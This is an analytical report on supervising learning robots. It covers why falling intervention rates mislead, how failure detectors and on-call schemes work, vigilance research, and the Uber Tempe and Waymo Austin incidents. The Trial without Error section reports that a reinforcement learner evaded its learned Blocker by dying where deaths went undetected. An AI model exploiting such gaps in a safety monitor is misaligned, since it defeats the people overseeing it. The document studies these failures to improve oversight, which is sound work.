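Suppose one person continuously monitors one robot for an eight-hour shift, and the share of working time spent on interventions falls from 30 percent to 3 percent.

| Intervention rate | Time at the controls | Time only watching | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 h 24 min | 5 h 36 min | 8 h |
| 10% | 48 min | 7 h 12 min | 8 h |
| 3% | 14 min | 7 h 46 min | 8 h |

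When the time a robot needs correction falls from 30 percent of the supervisor's eight-hour shift to 3 percent, the supervisor still works the full shift and the company pays the same wages. Corrections also become more expensive as training data, because the company pays for 33 minutes of the supervisor's time to get one minute of correction, up from 3.3 minutes.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Sirius "still requires the human to constantly monitor the robot", and they call the percentage of intervention a simplistic measure of workload. The operators in *Mulligan* also supervised every training run, however well the robot was doing.

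In an extreme example from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots practised from 10:37 to 18:30 in one training run without any demonstrations or corrections from people. The intervention rate was zero if only corrections are counted. But operators still monitored the robots' safety, recorded whether attempts had succeeded and put the objects back for the next try. The robots stopped for an hour at noon while the operators had lunch.

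A company saves labour only when each supervisor looks after more robots. If one person supervises k robots, each hour of robot work takes 1/k hours of supervision, whatever the intervention rate. The intervention rate only limits how many robots one person can supervise. If each robot needs correcting for a share r of its working time, that number cannot exceed 1/r, because the corrections would take longer than the whole shift. The limit is three robots at 30 percent and 33 at 3 percent. In practice it is lower, because several robots may need help at once.

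Learning increases the number of robots one person can supervise, but nobody can watch 33 robots as closely as one. A company that wants to save money by using fewer supervisors must either accept that they will miss more mistakes or find another way to notice them, such as ARMADA's software, which calls an operator.

### Why fewer interventions may not mean a safer robot

A falling intervention rate is weak evidence that a robot is becoming safer to leave alone, partly because many interventions have nothing to do with harm. *UniIntervene* (2026) concludes that the main drawback of training robots this way is slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure. Suppose a supervisor steps in 100 times a week, 95 times because the robot is stuck and five times to prevent damage. If training eliminates 90 of the stuck cases and none of the dangerous ones, interventions fall by 90 percent,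 but the robot is no safer to leave alone.

The intervention rate also leaves out mistakes that nobody corrects. In *Mulligan*, the robot and its operator completed 98 percent of 1,009 training runs, so about 20 failed even though somebody was watching. Mistakes the operator could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table, ended a run as a failure. If a supervisor misses such a mistake, the rate does not rise, so an inattentive supervisor can make a robot look better than it is.

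Even a robot with a low intervention rate can be one that would rarely finish its work alone. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps for their real tasks, and in a later simulation study with 12 supervisors, the average takeover lasted about 15 steps. At that length, an intervention rate of 3 percent, or 30 steps in a 1,000-step task, would mean an average of two takeovers per task. If takeovers came at random, only about 14 percent of runs would have none. If every takeover was necessary, the robot would fail roughly six tasks in seven without its supervisor. If takeovers lasted 150 steps instead, the same 3 percent rate would leave about 82 percent of runs without one.

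### More tolerant supervisors

The intervention rate depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. The 12 supervisors in the later study by Liu and colleagues were university students, and only four had operated a robot remotely before. Each supervised 150 runs of the simulated nut task. The share of steps under human control ranged from 19 to 57 percent across supervisors. Liu and colleagues do not state whether everyone supervised the same policy, so some of the difference may come from the robot. Even so, a company could probably change its intervention rate considerably by changing its supervisors.

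The same supervisor may also become more tolerant of mistakes. Liu and colleagues interpret fewer and shorter takeovers as signs of growing trust, but trust can grow faster than the robot improves. For example, if a robot makes 100 small slips a day, a nervous new supervisor might correct 60 of them. A month later, having seen that most slips do no harm, the supervisor might correct only 20. Interventions would have fallen by two thirds even though the robot still made 100 slips a day.

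Testing the policy without help is a good check on whether the robot has improved or its operators have become more tolerant. Sirius's success rate without an operator rose while its intervention rate fell, so operator tolerance cannot explain the whole improvement. The ring task in *UniIntervene++* passed the same check. Solo tests are harder to justify in a home, where a failure might hurt someone. A company could instead mix recordings from different months and ask several people to mark where they would have stepped in, without telling them which recordings are older.

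### New homes and retrained policies

Experiments also leave out much of the variety that causes trouble in use. For the gear task, Liu and colleagues placed the gears at random within a square 12 centimetres wide. Yu and colleagues aligned the robot's starting position and the objects for every trial within a round. These controls make comparisons between methods fairer, but dishes in a home move more than 12 centimetres from one week to the next.

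When a company expands to new homes, its average intervention rate may rise even as its robots improve. Suppose robots in 100 homes need help 5 percent of the time, and training lowers that to 3 percent. If the company then adds 100 homes where robots need help 30 percent of the time, the average across all 200 is 16.5 percent. More worryingly, a company that stops adding homes can report a falling rate without being any better prepared for the next home. Rates for a robot's first week at each new site would show more clearly whether its skills carry over.

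Retraining can also damage skills the robot already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues keep data from earlier rounds partly so the policy stays robust. Amin and colleagues start each round of training from the original general model instead of the latest version, because they found this helped prevent drift over repeated rounds. The temporary drop in box output shows that a new round of training can make a robot slower before it gets better.

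A robot's average intervention rate can fall even as it gets worse at a task it seldom does. Suppose a household robot spends 98 percent of its time vacuuming and 2 percent carrying hot pans. After an update, its intervention rate for vacuuming falls from 10 to 5 percent, but its rate for pans rises from 5 to 50 percent. The overall rate drops from 9.9 to 5.9 percent, even though the robot has become much more dangerous. A company that uses intervention rates to decide when its supervisors can leave would have to measure the rate separately for each task, and restart the measurement after each update that changes how the robot does that task.

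## Whether a robot can tell when it needs help

A company that puts one person in charge of many robots relies on the robots, or on monitoring software, to signal when a robot needs help. Under this arrangement, called robot-gated control, the supervisor learns of a problem only if an alarm goes off. If a gripper closes on a wine glass at a bad angle and no alarm follows, the glass breaks even though the supervisor was free to help. The company can stop watching its robots continuously only where software detects trouble reliably and early enough for someone to act.

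A robot that is about to tip a pan of hot water needs to raise an alarm early enough for a person to answer, understand the scene and respond before the pan moves. It needs much less warning if it stops by itself when the alarm goes off, provided that stopping is safe.

### Nine real alarms out of 109

Suppose a household robot performs 10,000 actions in a 40-hour week, and 10 of them are dangerous. A detector catches 90 percent of the dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the safe ones. Over the week, it catches nine dangerous actions, misses one, and raises about 100 false alarms. Only nine of the about 109 alarms, or 8 percent, are real.

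Most alarms are false because dangerous actions are rare, and the proportion of false alarms rises as the robot becomes safer. If training reduces dangerous actions from ten a week to one, the detector still raises about 101 alarms a week, and on average fewer than one of them is real.

Developers can make a detector more or less sensitive by moving its alarm threshold. The table adds two invented settings to the example and assumes a person needs one minute to deal with each alarm.

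| Dangers caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms per week | Dangers missed per week | Most robots one person can serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 509 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1% | 109 | 1 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 15 | 5 | 160 |

At the middle setting, the 22 robots would together perform 22 dangerous actions a week without an alarm. At the least sensitive setting, 160 robots would perform 800. Many of these actions might end harmlessly, but nobody would be watching them. For each person to supervise more robots without missing more dangerous actions, a company needs a detector that distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones more accurately.

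### Where a warning can come from

Most detectors calculate a score while the robot works and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common score measures how much several copies of the policy disagree about what to do in the current situation. Engineers train each copy on a different random sample of the same demonstrations. The copies tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they had little. The method assumes that the copies will not all make the same mistake, which is doubtful because they learned from the same people in the same rooms.

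Variation can also be harmless. If some demonstrators reached around a vase on the left and others on the right, the robot's proposals may differ widely although both routes are safe. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, account for this by drawing many action sequences from one policy and measuring their entropy, which stays low when the sequences fall into a few tight groups, such as left and right, and rises when they scatter.

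Another score comes from a second model, trained on earlier runs to estimate the robot's chance of finishing the task from a given situation. It can flag moments that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg, where all the copies may agree on an action that still needs great precision. The estimate is reliable only in situations close to those in the training data, so a model trained without wet plates may estimate the same chance of success for a wet plate as for a dry one.

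A third kind of score measures distance from familiar data. Römer and colleagues train one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose random settings never change, on observations from successful runs. The gap between the two networks' outputs is small in situations similar to those runs and larger in unfamiliar ones. *SentryVLA* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the policy's internal state lies from its usual values, relative to how much those values normally vary.

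This approach assumes that unfamiliar situations lead to trouble, but some unfamiliar things, such as a new tablecloth, are harmless. Römer and colleagues' detector therefore raises an alarm only if unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions occur together over a short period. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more failures. Suppose two independent detectors each catch 90 percent of failures and have a 1 percent false alarm rate. Raising an alarm when either detects a problem would catch 99 percent of failures, with a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. Requiring both would catch 81 percent, with a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent. Real signals overlap, so the difference would be smaller.

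### ThriftyDAgger and the budget for requests

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot call a person when either novelty (disagreement among policies) or risk (one minus the estimated chance of success) is high. The supervisor chooses how often the robot should ask for help, such as at 1 percent of steps. The software then sets each threshold at a level that only 1 percent of the robot's earlier situations exceeded. The software returns control to the robot when the robot would choose nearly the same action as the person and the estimated risk is low.

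In simulation, a robot arm learned to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 after HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over. Removing either the novelty signal or the risk signal reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49, which suggests that the two signals detect different problems. However, ThriftyDAgger's supervisor contributed about twice as many actions per training run, so some of the advantage may come from extra data. With a person available to help, each method succeeded in all 20 trials, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

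A study with ten participants is more relevant to on-call supervision. Each participant supervised three simulated robots at once. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory card game until a robot called for help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks with fewer interventions. Waiting for calls worked better than dividing attention, even among only three robots. But the worst result was a misplaced simulated ring, so the study cannot show how many harmful mistakes would happen without a call.

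The budget also ties the alarm threshold to the supervisor's free time instead of the danger. Hoque and colleagues suggest setting the budget much lower at night, when fewer operators may be available. This is sensible for laundry, but a robot carrying hot soup would continue at night through situations in which it would have called someone during the day.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses calibration cases, for which people already know the right answer, to set a threshold that bounds the error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's next step. In one example, the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

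The language model lists possible steps and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. For each of N calibration cases, the engineers calculate

score = 1 − confidence in the right step

They sort these scores from lowest to highest, choose an acceptable error rate ε, and set q to the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every step in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q. If exactly one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

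With 400 cases and an error rate of 15 percent, q is the 341st score. Suppose it is 0.7, so the robot keeps steps with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

If new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the method keeps the right step among the options with probability at least 1 − ε, however poor the model's confidences are. For the whole task to succeed, the robot must also identify the objects correctly and carry out the step, and the person must answer correctly. The bound is an average over all cases, so the permitted 15 percent of errors could include every case involving a metal bowl. An informative threshold takes at least 1/ε − 1 calibration cases, which is 99 for an error rate of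 1 percent and 9,999 for 1 in 10,000.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in an office kitchen with a target success rate of 85 percent. It chose the right plan in 87 percent of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76 percent because it sometimes moved incorrectly even with the right plan. The robot asked for help in 67 percent of trials, compared with 81 percent for a simpler method that chose the right plan equally often. In a food-sorting task with several steps, where the target was 75 percent, the robot needed help in 92 percent of trials. The researchers made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary chores should need fewer questions.

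### ARMADA's alarms for mugs and marbles

KnowNo can detect that an instruction is ambiguous, but not that a mug is slipping. ARMADA's detector, FLOAT, checks the robot's movement. It uses optimal transport to match moments in the run so far to moments in each recorded demonstration with the smallest total difference. The difference from the closest demonstration is the score, and successful runs determine the threshold. At each stage, Yu and colleagues adjusted the threshold over 30 runs, then fixed it and tested the detector on 30 more.

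The detector's reported accuracy is nearly 95 percent across four tasks. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs in which the detector raised an alarm and the share of successful runs in which it did not. The detailed results for two of the tasks differ considerably.

| Task | Failed runs caught | Failed runs missed | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring marbles | 98% | 2% | 9% |
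| Hanging a mug | 78% | 22% | 18% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the headline result, because the four-task average would be 93.7 percent even if FLOAT had made no errors on the other two tasks. More importantly, the average does not show that more than one in five failed mug runs raised no alarm.

FLOAT can also raise an alarm late, because it reacts only after the run has departed from the demonstrations. In one example, it flagged an early failure only after a noticeable delay. In another, it raised a false alarm because the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug that it eventually hung correctly. Rewinding lets ARMADA recover from spilled marbles after a late alarm, but it would not undo an injury such as a scald.

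### Detectors for general-purpose robots

FLOAT needs demonstrations of the task it monitors, but companies want household robots to do chores that nobody has demonstrated. *SAFE* (2025) describes a single detector for many tasks. The detector reads a general-purpose policy's internal signals, which tend to fall in the same region when the robot is failing, even on different tasks. Engineers train the detector on successful and failed runs of some tasks and test it on others.

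The detector's best version scored 78 on unseen tasks, averaged over four sets of simulated tests, compared with 74 for the best alternative. The score, ROC-AUC, is the percentage chance that a random failed run looks more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect detector 100. At 78, the detector ranks such a pair wrongly about 22 percent of the time. This is a real improvement, and the detector adds less than a millisecond of computing per decision, but it is far from accurate enough to be the only protection against harm.

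SAFE also uses conformal prediction to limit false alarms. Engineers calibrate the threshold on successful runs so that at most a chosen share of such runs, say 5 percent, will raise an alarm. This does not limit missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet the requirement. Even the limit on false alarms depends on new runs being similar to the calibration runs, but the engineers calibrate on familiar tasks and test on unfamiliar ones.

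A robot's alarms sometimes come early enough to be useful. *SAFE* reports accurate failure detection early in some simulated runs, potentially before a person would have judged that the robot had failed. In two examples from a real arm, however, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm after a slip can help someone finish the job, but it comes too late to prevent damage such as a broken glass.

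Newer work focuses on timing. For *FailureSpot* (2026), people examined recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. Researchers can then check whether an alarm came at the right moment, instead of giving full credit for one at the end of a failed run. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to warn before an action starts. Their system predicts where the proposed action will lead and estimates the risk of both the current and predicted situations. They report a good balance of accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots.

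A confident robot may also keep doing the wrong thing without showing hesitation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two checks. One compares overlapping action plans to detect whether the policy keeps changing course. The other uses a model that understands images and language to assess from video whether the task is progressing. The second check can catch a robot that steadily repeats a useless movement, but Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and raise alarms only after an error is visible.

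Most of these detectors look for task failure, not harm. In SAFE's training data, a run counts as a success if the robot completes the task, even if it breaks a wine glass along the way, so the detector would learn not to raise an alarm in similar runs. A detector meant to prevent harm needs examples labelled for harm, including dangerous moments in runs that ended well.

### Sharing a few people among many robots

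When several robots raise alarms at once, ARMADA gives the oldest request to the next free operator. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead scores every robot's urgency at each step and sends any free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that isn't already being helped. The supervisor stays for a minimum time to avoid jumping between robots. The whole fleet then learns from the supervisors' actions, an arrangement called interactive fleet learning.

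Their preferred ranking puts robots that can no longer continue first, such as a humanoid that has fallen over. Next come robots whose policy is uncertain, and then robots that seem likely to fall or get stuck. Early in training, the software ignores fallen robots so that supervisors can spend their time on demonstrations. Hoque and colleagues judge each method by its return on human effort:

(supervisors ÷ robots) × tasks completed ÷ (1 + time people spent helping)

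The main experiments simulated 100 robots learning to walk on two legs, walk on four legs or turn a cube in one hand. The ten supervisors were programs that had already mastered the tasks. The preferred ranking completed the most tasks in all three settings, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. In a physical test, four robot arms pushed a cube to a target while two people helped over the internet by choosing among four possible pushes. The same ranking did best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues think the margin was small partly because people choose different but equally good pushes, which makes a policy seem uncertain when it needs no help.

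These experiments show that the order in which robots get help can greatly affect how much they accomplish. They do not establish how many robots one person can safely serve, because the simulation assumes that supervisors understand every situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay. Under the preferred ranking, a robot that has already fallen gets help before one that is about to fall. This makes sense if a fall only wastes time, but not if a 60-kilogram humanoid might land on a child. On the cube task, the ranking led to more drops, possibly because robots that got help quickly had more chances to drop the cube again. A household fleet would need a ranking that puts imminent harm first, even if the robots completed fewer chores.

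### Training a program to block dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to replace the human supervisor entirely. They trained a program to play Atari games by reinforcement learning and defined certain events in the games as catastrophic. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game, blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. A second program, the Blocker, learned from those decisions which actions to stop, then took over from the person permanently while the game ran at full speed.

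Without oversight, the learning program caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, it caused none in Pong, where the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where it must not shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, where the character must not die on the first level, the Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 50 but did not eliminate them. An earlier version of the Blocker failed badly after 16 million frames, when the program learned to replay part of the level for more points by dying in the top right corner, where the Blocker did not detect deaths.

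In Pong, penalties without a Blocker were not enough. The learning program kept returning to catastrophic actions because continued training erased what it had learned about avoiding them. A Blocker that stays in place avoids this problem, and the Pong Blocker also worked on other learning programs, including one trained to seek out the catastrophe. Developers could in principle keep a Blocker when they retrain a robot's policy, as they would keep a fixed override, though a learned Blocker can fail in unfamiliar situations.

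It also needs examples of catastrophes, and these take longer to collect as they become rarer. Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, so collecting them took a little over four hours of the person's time. Once the learning program had mostly learned to avoid the catastrophe, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days without a break, even though the rule is very simple.

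A household robot that is already fairly safe presents the same difficulty, because its supervisor must watch many harmless actions to record a few dangerous ones. Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately seeking out catastrophes, which a robot company could do in a test kitchen with plastic glasses and cold water. They also suggest calling a person only near danger or in unfamiliar situations, but the software that decides when to call must not miss any new kind of catastrophe. The more recent *UniIntervene++* uses a learned program to time interventions, make corrections and return control, but still keeps human takeover as a backup.

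### Confident mistakes in unfamiliar homes

A robot's failure detector may be least reliable when the robot most needs help. Several copies of a policy may all mistake a glass hob for a worktop, and a model that estimates success may have had no glass hobs in its training data. *SAFE* tested whether two policies' confidence in their chosen actions could reveal failures. On unseen tasks, detection based on this confidence scored between 54 and 62 on average, not much better than guessing.

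Calibration can fail under ordinary changes. When Yu and colleagues tested a rival detector with a conformal threshold, it raised false alarms in most successful runs. They suspect that the robot's varied starting positions and large workspace violated the method's assumptions. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds deliberately altered examples to training and calibration to make detectors more robust. This should help with the kinds of change developers anticipate, but not necessarily with others.

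Supporters of on-call help can reply that caution is adjustable. When a robot enters a new home, the company can lower the threshold for asking and accept more requests. Ren and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they switched to a language model that was worse at the multiple-choice questions, the system still chose the right plan 87 percent of the time because it asked for help more often, in 86 percent of cases rather than 67.

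But a lower threshold helps only if dangerous actions receive higher scores than most safe ones. Ren and colleagues also tested a method that asked the language model the same question with 20 different prompts and counted its answers. In some cases the model never chose the right step, so that step scored zero, and beyond a certain point more requests no longer improved the results. If a detector rates tipping a pan as safer than wiping a table, it can flag the tipping only by also raising an alarm on every wipe, so the supervisor must again watch almost continuously.

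A company could instead keep someone watching the robot in each new home until the company has collected enough calibration data there. Limiting false alarms to 1 percent would take at least 99 successful runs of a task, or a little over three months if the robot loads a dishwasher once a day. Measuring how often the detector misses danger would also require dangerous runs, which are better staged in a test kitchen than collected in a family's home.

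## Who can supervise well, and whether they catch mistakes in time

If a robot makes a dangerous mistake without raising an alarm, only someone who is already watching can step in. That person could be the developer's employee beside the robot, a remote operator, a co-worker who has learned to use the stop button, or the owner. They differ in what they can see and how fast they can act, but all of them find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes.

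### Four kinds of supervisor

| Supervisor | What they can see | How fast they can act | Training | Robots per person | Whose interests they serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee on site | The robot and everything around it | About a second, if watching | Weeks | Usually one | The developer's |
| Remote employee or contractor | What the robot's cameras show | One to two seconds if already watching, longer if on call | Days to about two months | One when steering, dozens when on call | The developer's or the contractor's |
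| Trained co-worker | The robot and the workplace, between other tasks | About a second, if nearby and looking | Hours or days | A few, in passing | Their own safety and their employer's output |
| Owner or bystander | Whatever happens near them | About a second, if looking and able to stop the robot | Little or none | One | Their own and their household's |

Companies have described their employees' training in some detail. There is little comparable evidence about co-workers, owners and bystanders, so the lower half of the table is mostly estimates.

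Uber trained its test-car operators for at least three weeks, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians. Motional told Senator Markey in a March 2026 letter that it trains its remote agents for about 60 days. May Mobility's agents start with simulations, then move on to real vehicles on private roads before working with vehicles in traffic.

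An owner has no such training but knows which glass is an heirloom and which door the toddler comes through. Owners also have little reason to watch, since they gain little from a robot that loads the dishwasher if they have to stand over it. A co-worker in a factory has a similar problem, because watching the robot takes time away from their own job.

Supervisors' interests affect when they step in. A developer's employee may hesitate to interrupt a paid job over a slip that is probably harmless. An owner has more to lose if something breaks, but a Tau customer who stops the robot may forfeit the fee. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, according to its letter to Markey. Those goals can conflict when an agent should look at a picture twice.

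An attentive person in the room is better than any remote operator at stopping a sudden movement, but a trained remote operator is probably better than the owner at finishing a difficult grasp. A company that needs both may need two people, and must then make clear which of them is responsible for pressing stop.

### How far an arm moves before it stops

A remote operator sees a slightly old picture, takes time to react, and sends a command that takes time to arrive. Until then, the robot moves

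speed × (delay to the operator + reaction time + delay back)

If a limb moves at 1 metre a second, the supervisor takes one second to react, and the signal is delayed by 250 milliseconds each way, the limb travels 1 × (0.25 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5 metres, plus the braking distance, before it stops. That is longer than a human arm, so a human-sized robot would usually have finished its swing and hit whatever was in the way.

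Two thirds of that distance comes from the person's reaction time, so the limb would travel a metre even with a supervisor in the same room and no connection delay. A one-second reaction is also optimistic, because the operator who supervised the robot arm for Liu and colleagues took about two seconds. That would make the distance 2.5 metres over the same connection.

In 2026, the driverless car companies gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey figures for their connection delays. The table combines these delays with the same one-second reaction and imaginary limb. Where a company gave only one figure, the calculation uses it for both directions.

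| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual | 100–140 ms | 1.2–1.3 m |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | 1.3 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 1.4 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | 1.4 m |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | 1.5 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 1.7 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 2.0 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay. The omission matters more for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive. A remote driver corrects the steering continuously, so if the picture is old, they correct for a position the car has already left. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

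Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office does not specify whether that delay is one-way or round-trip. If it is round-trip, Waymo's American connection is at the threshold, and only May Mobility's usual connection is below it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no research or federal standard that defines how long a delay is dangerous in remote assistance. A single limit would probably not be very useful. A stationary car can wait an extra half second for an operator to confirm whether a road is closed, but the same delay could cause an accident if the operator is steering the car past a child. Household robots likewise need a stricter limit when an operator is guiding a knife than when the operator is choosing which plate to wash next.

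### Why people stop noticing

These calculations assume that the supervisor is paying attention. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, once a second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter of them after that.

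Lisanne Bainbridge applied this research to automated factories and aircraft in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". She observed that designers automate as much as they can and then ask people to watch for failures. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour if little happens. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, but they have to take over when the situation is unusually difficult. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in training their operators.

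Her point about lost skills applies to learning robots. A Tau operator who steers a robot through bed-making every day stays good at steering it. Once the robot can make most beds alone, the operator takes over only for the worst tangles and gets less practice with the controls.

The NTSB reviewed later research and found the same weakness in air traffic control, simulated industrial monitoring and aviation crashes. It calls the problem automation complacency, meaning that people watch a system less carefully than they should, usually because it rarely fails. People are less complacent when the task is simple. The agency concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

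Supervisors can also fail to intervene when they are looking straight at a hazard. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published experiments in which drivers on a test track supervised a car that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly. After about half an hour, it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in the road. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers hit an object they were looking at. Many of them apparently expected the car to avoid it.

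Someone watching a robot clean a kitchen sees more variety than Mackworth's volunteers did and may stay alert longer. However, they may have to tell a careless movement from an unusual but safe one, which is harder than spotting a double jump on a dial.

### When a better robot does more harm

If supervisors become less attentive as a robot improves, the combination can become more dangerous. The rate of harm is

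mistakes per hour × share of mistakes the supervisor misses

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that every mistake the supervisor misses does harm.

| Mistakes per hour | Share missed | Harm per hour with a supervisor | Harm per hour without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Suppose a robot's mistakes fall from 1 to 0.1 an hour, while the share its supervisor misses rises from 1 to 20 percent. Harm, counted as missed mistakes, then doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 an hour. The supervisor is still worth keeping, because without one harm would be five times as high, at 0.1 an hour. If the robot keeps improving, harm eventually falls again however inattentive the supervisor becomes, because there can't be more missed mistakes than mistakes. The most dangerous stage in this example is the middle one, when the robot is good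 enough to bore its supervisor but still makes mistakes fairly often.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. In 1,000 pictures, that means about 35 missed objects in the first case and three in the second. The number of misses fell, even though the volunteers missed a larger share, because the objects were so much rarer. It is unclear how often the missed share rises this steeply.

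The experiment suggests that ordinary inattention usually will not cancel out a large improvement in the robot. The danger is greater when a supervisor stops watching altogether. A supervisor who looks away for a third of a shift will miss roughly a third of the mistakes that need an immediate response, however rare those mistakes are. Uber's operator in Tempe, Arizona, looked away for nearly that share of her last trip.

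### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour along a lit road while Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across it, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, it could no longer avoid one. Its design did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe, and Uber was relying on the operator to act.

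The operator of Uber's self-driving test car had completed the same route 73 times with the car in control, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance the previous quarter. According to the NTSB, she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, long enough for a car at 45 miles per hour to cover half a kilometre. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up with one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, at 39 miles per hour, killing her.

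The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator therefore had enough time to react but was not paying attention. This lapse was more extreme than those of Mackworth's volunteers, who were trying to notice the jumps, because someone watching television has stopped trying. The NTSB treats such long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which is plausible after 73 trips on the same route, but breaks and shorter shifts would not necessarily have helped.

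Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests, because its radar and the radar in Uber's system could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system alone avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber later changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together. The simulations are strong evidence for the third view of supervision, because they show that a safeguard already fitted to the car would probably have saved Herzberg with nobody watching the road.

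About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. Previously, one person watched the road while the other took notes on the system. A new tablet made note-taking easier, so the company gave both jobs to the driver, who then had to look away from the road to use it. Cameras filming each operator could have revealed distraction, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash.

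### A wrong answer in Austin

In Tempe, a person failed to correct the machine's mistake. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car acted correctly at first, but a person's input then led it to make a mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop signs extended. The empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

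The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's signs were still out. Four human drivers had already passed the bus illegally, and another followed the Waymo past it. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is still investigating and has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer.

Markey's office responded by asking whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. But the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so requiring agents to work in the United States would not have prevented the mistake. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation unless the delay lasted many seconds, because the bus and the car were both stationary.

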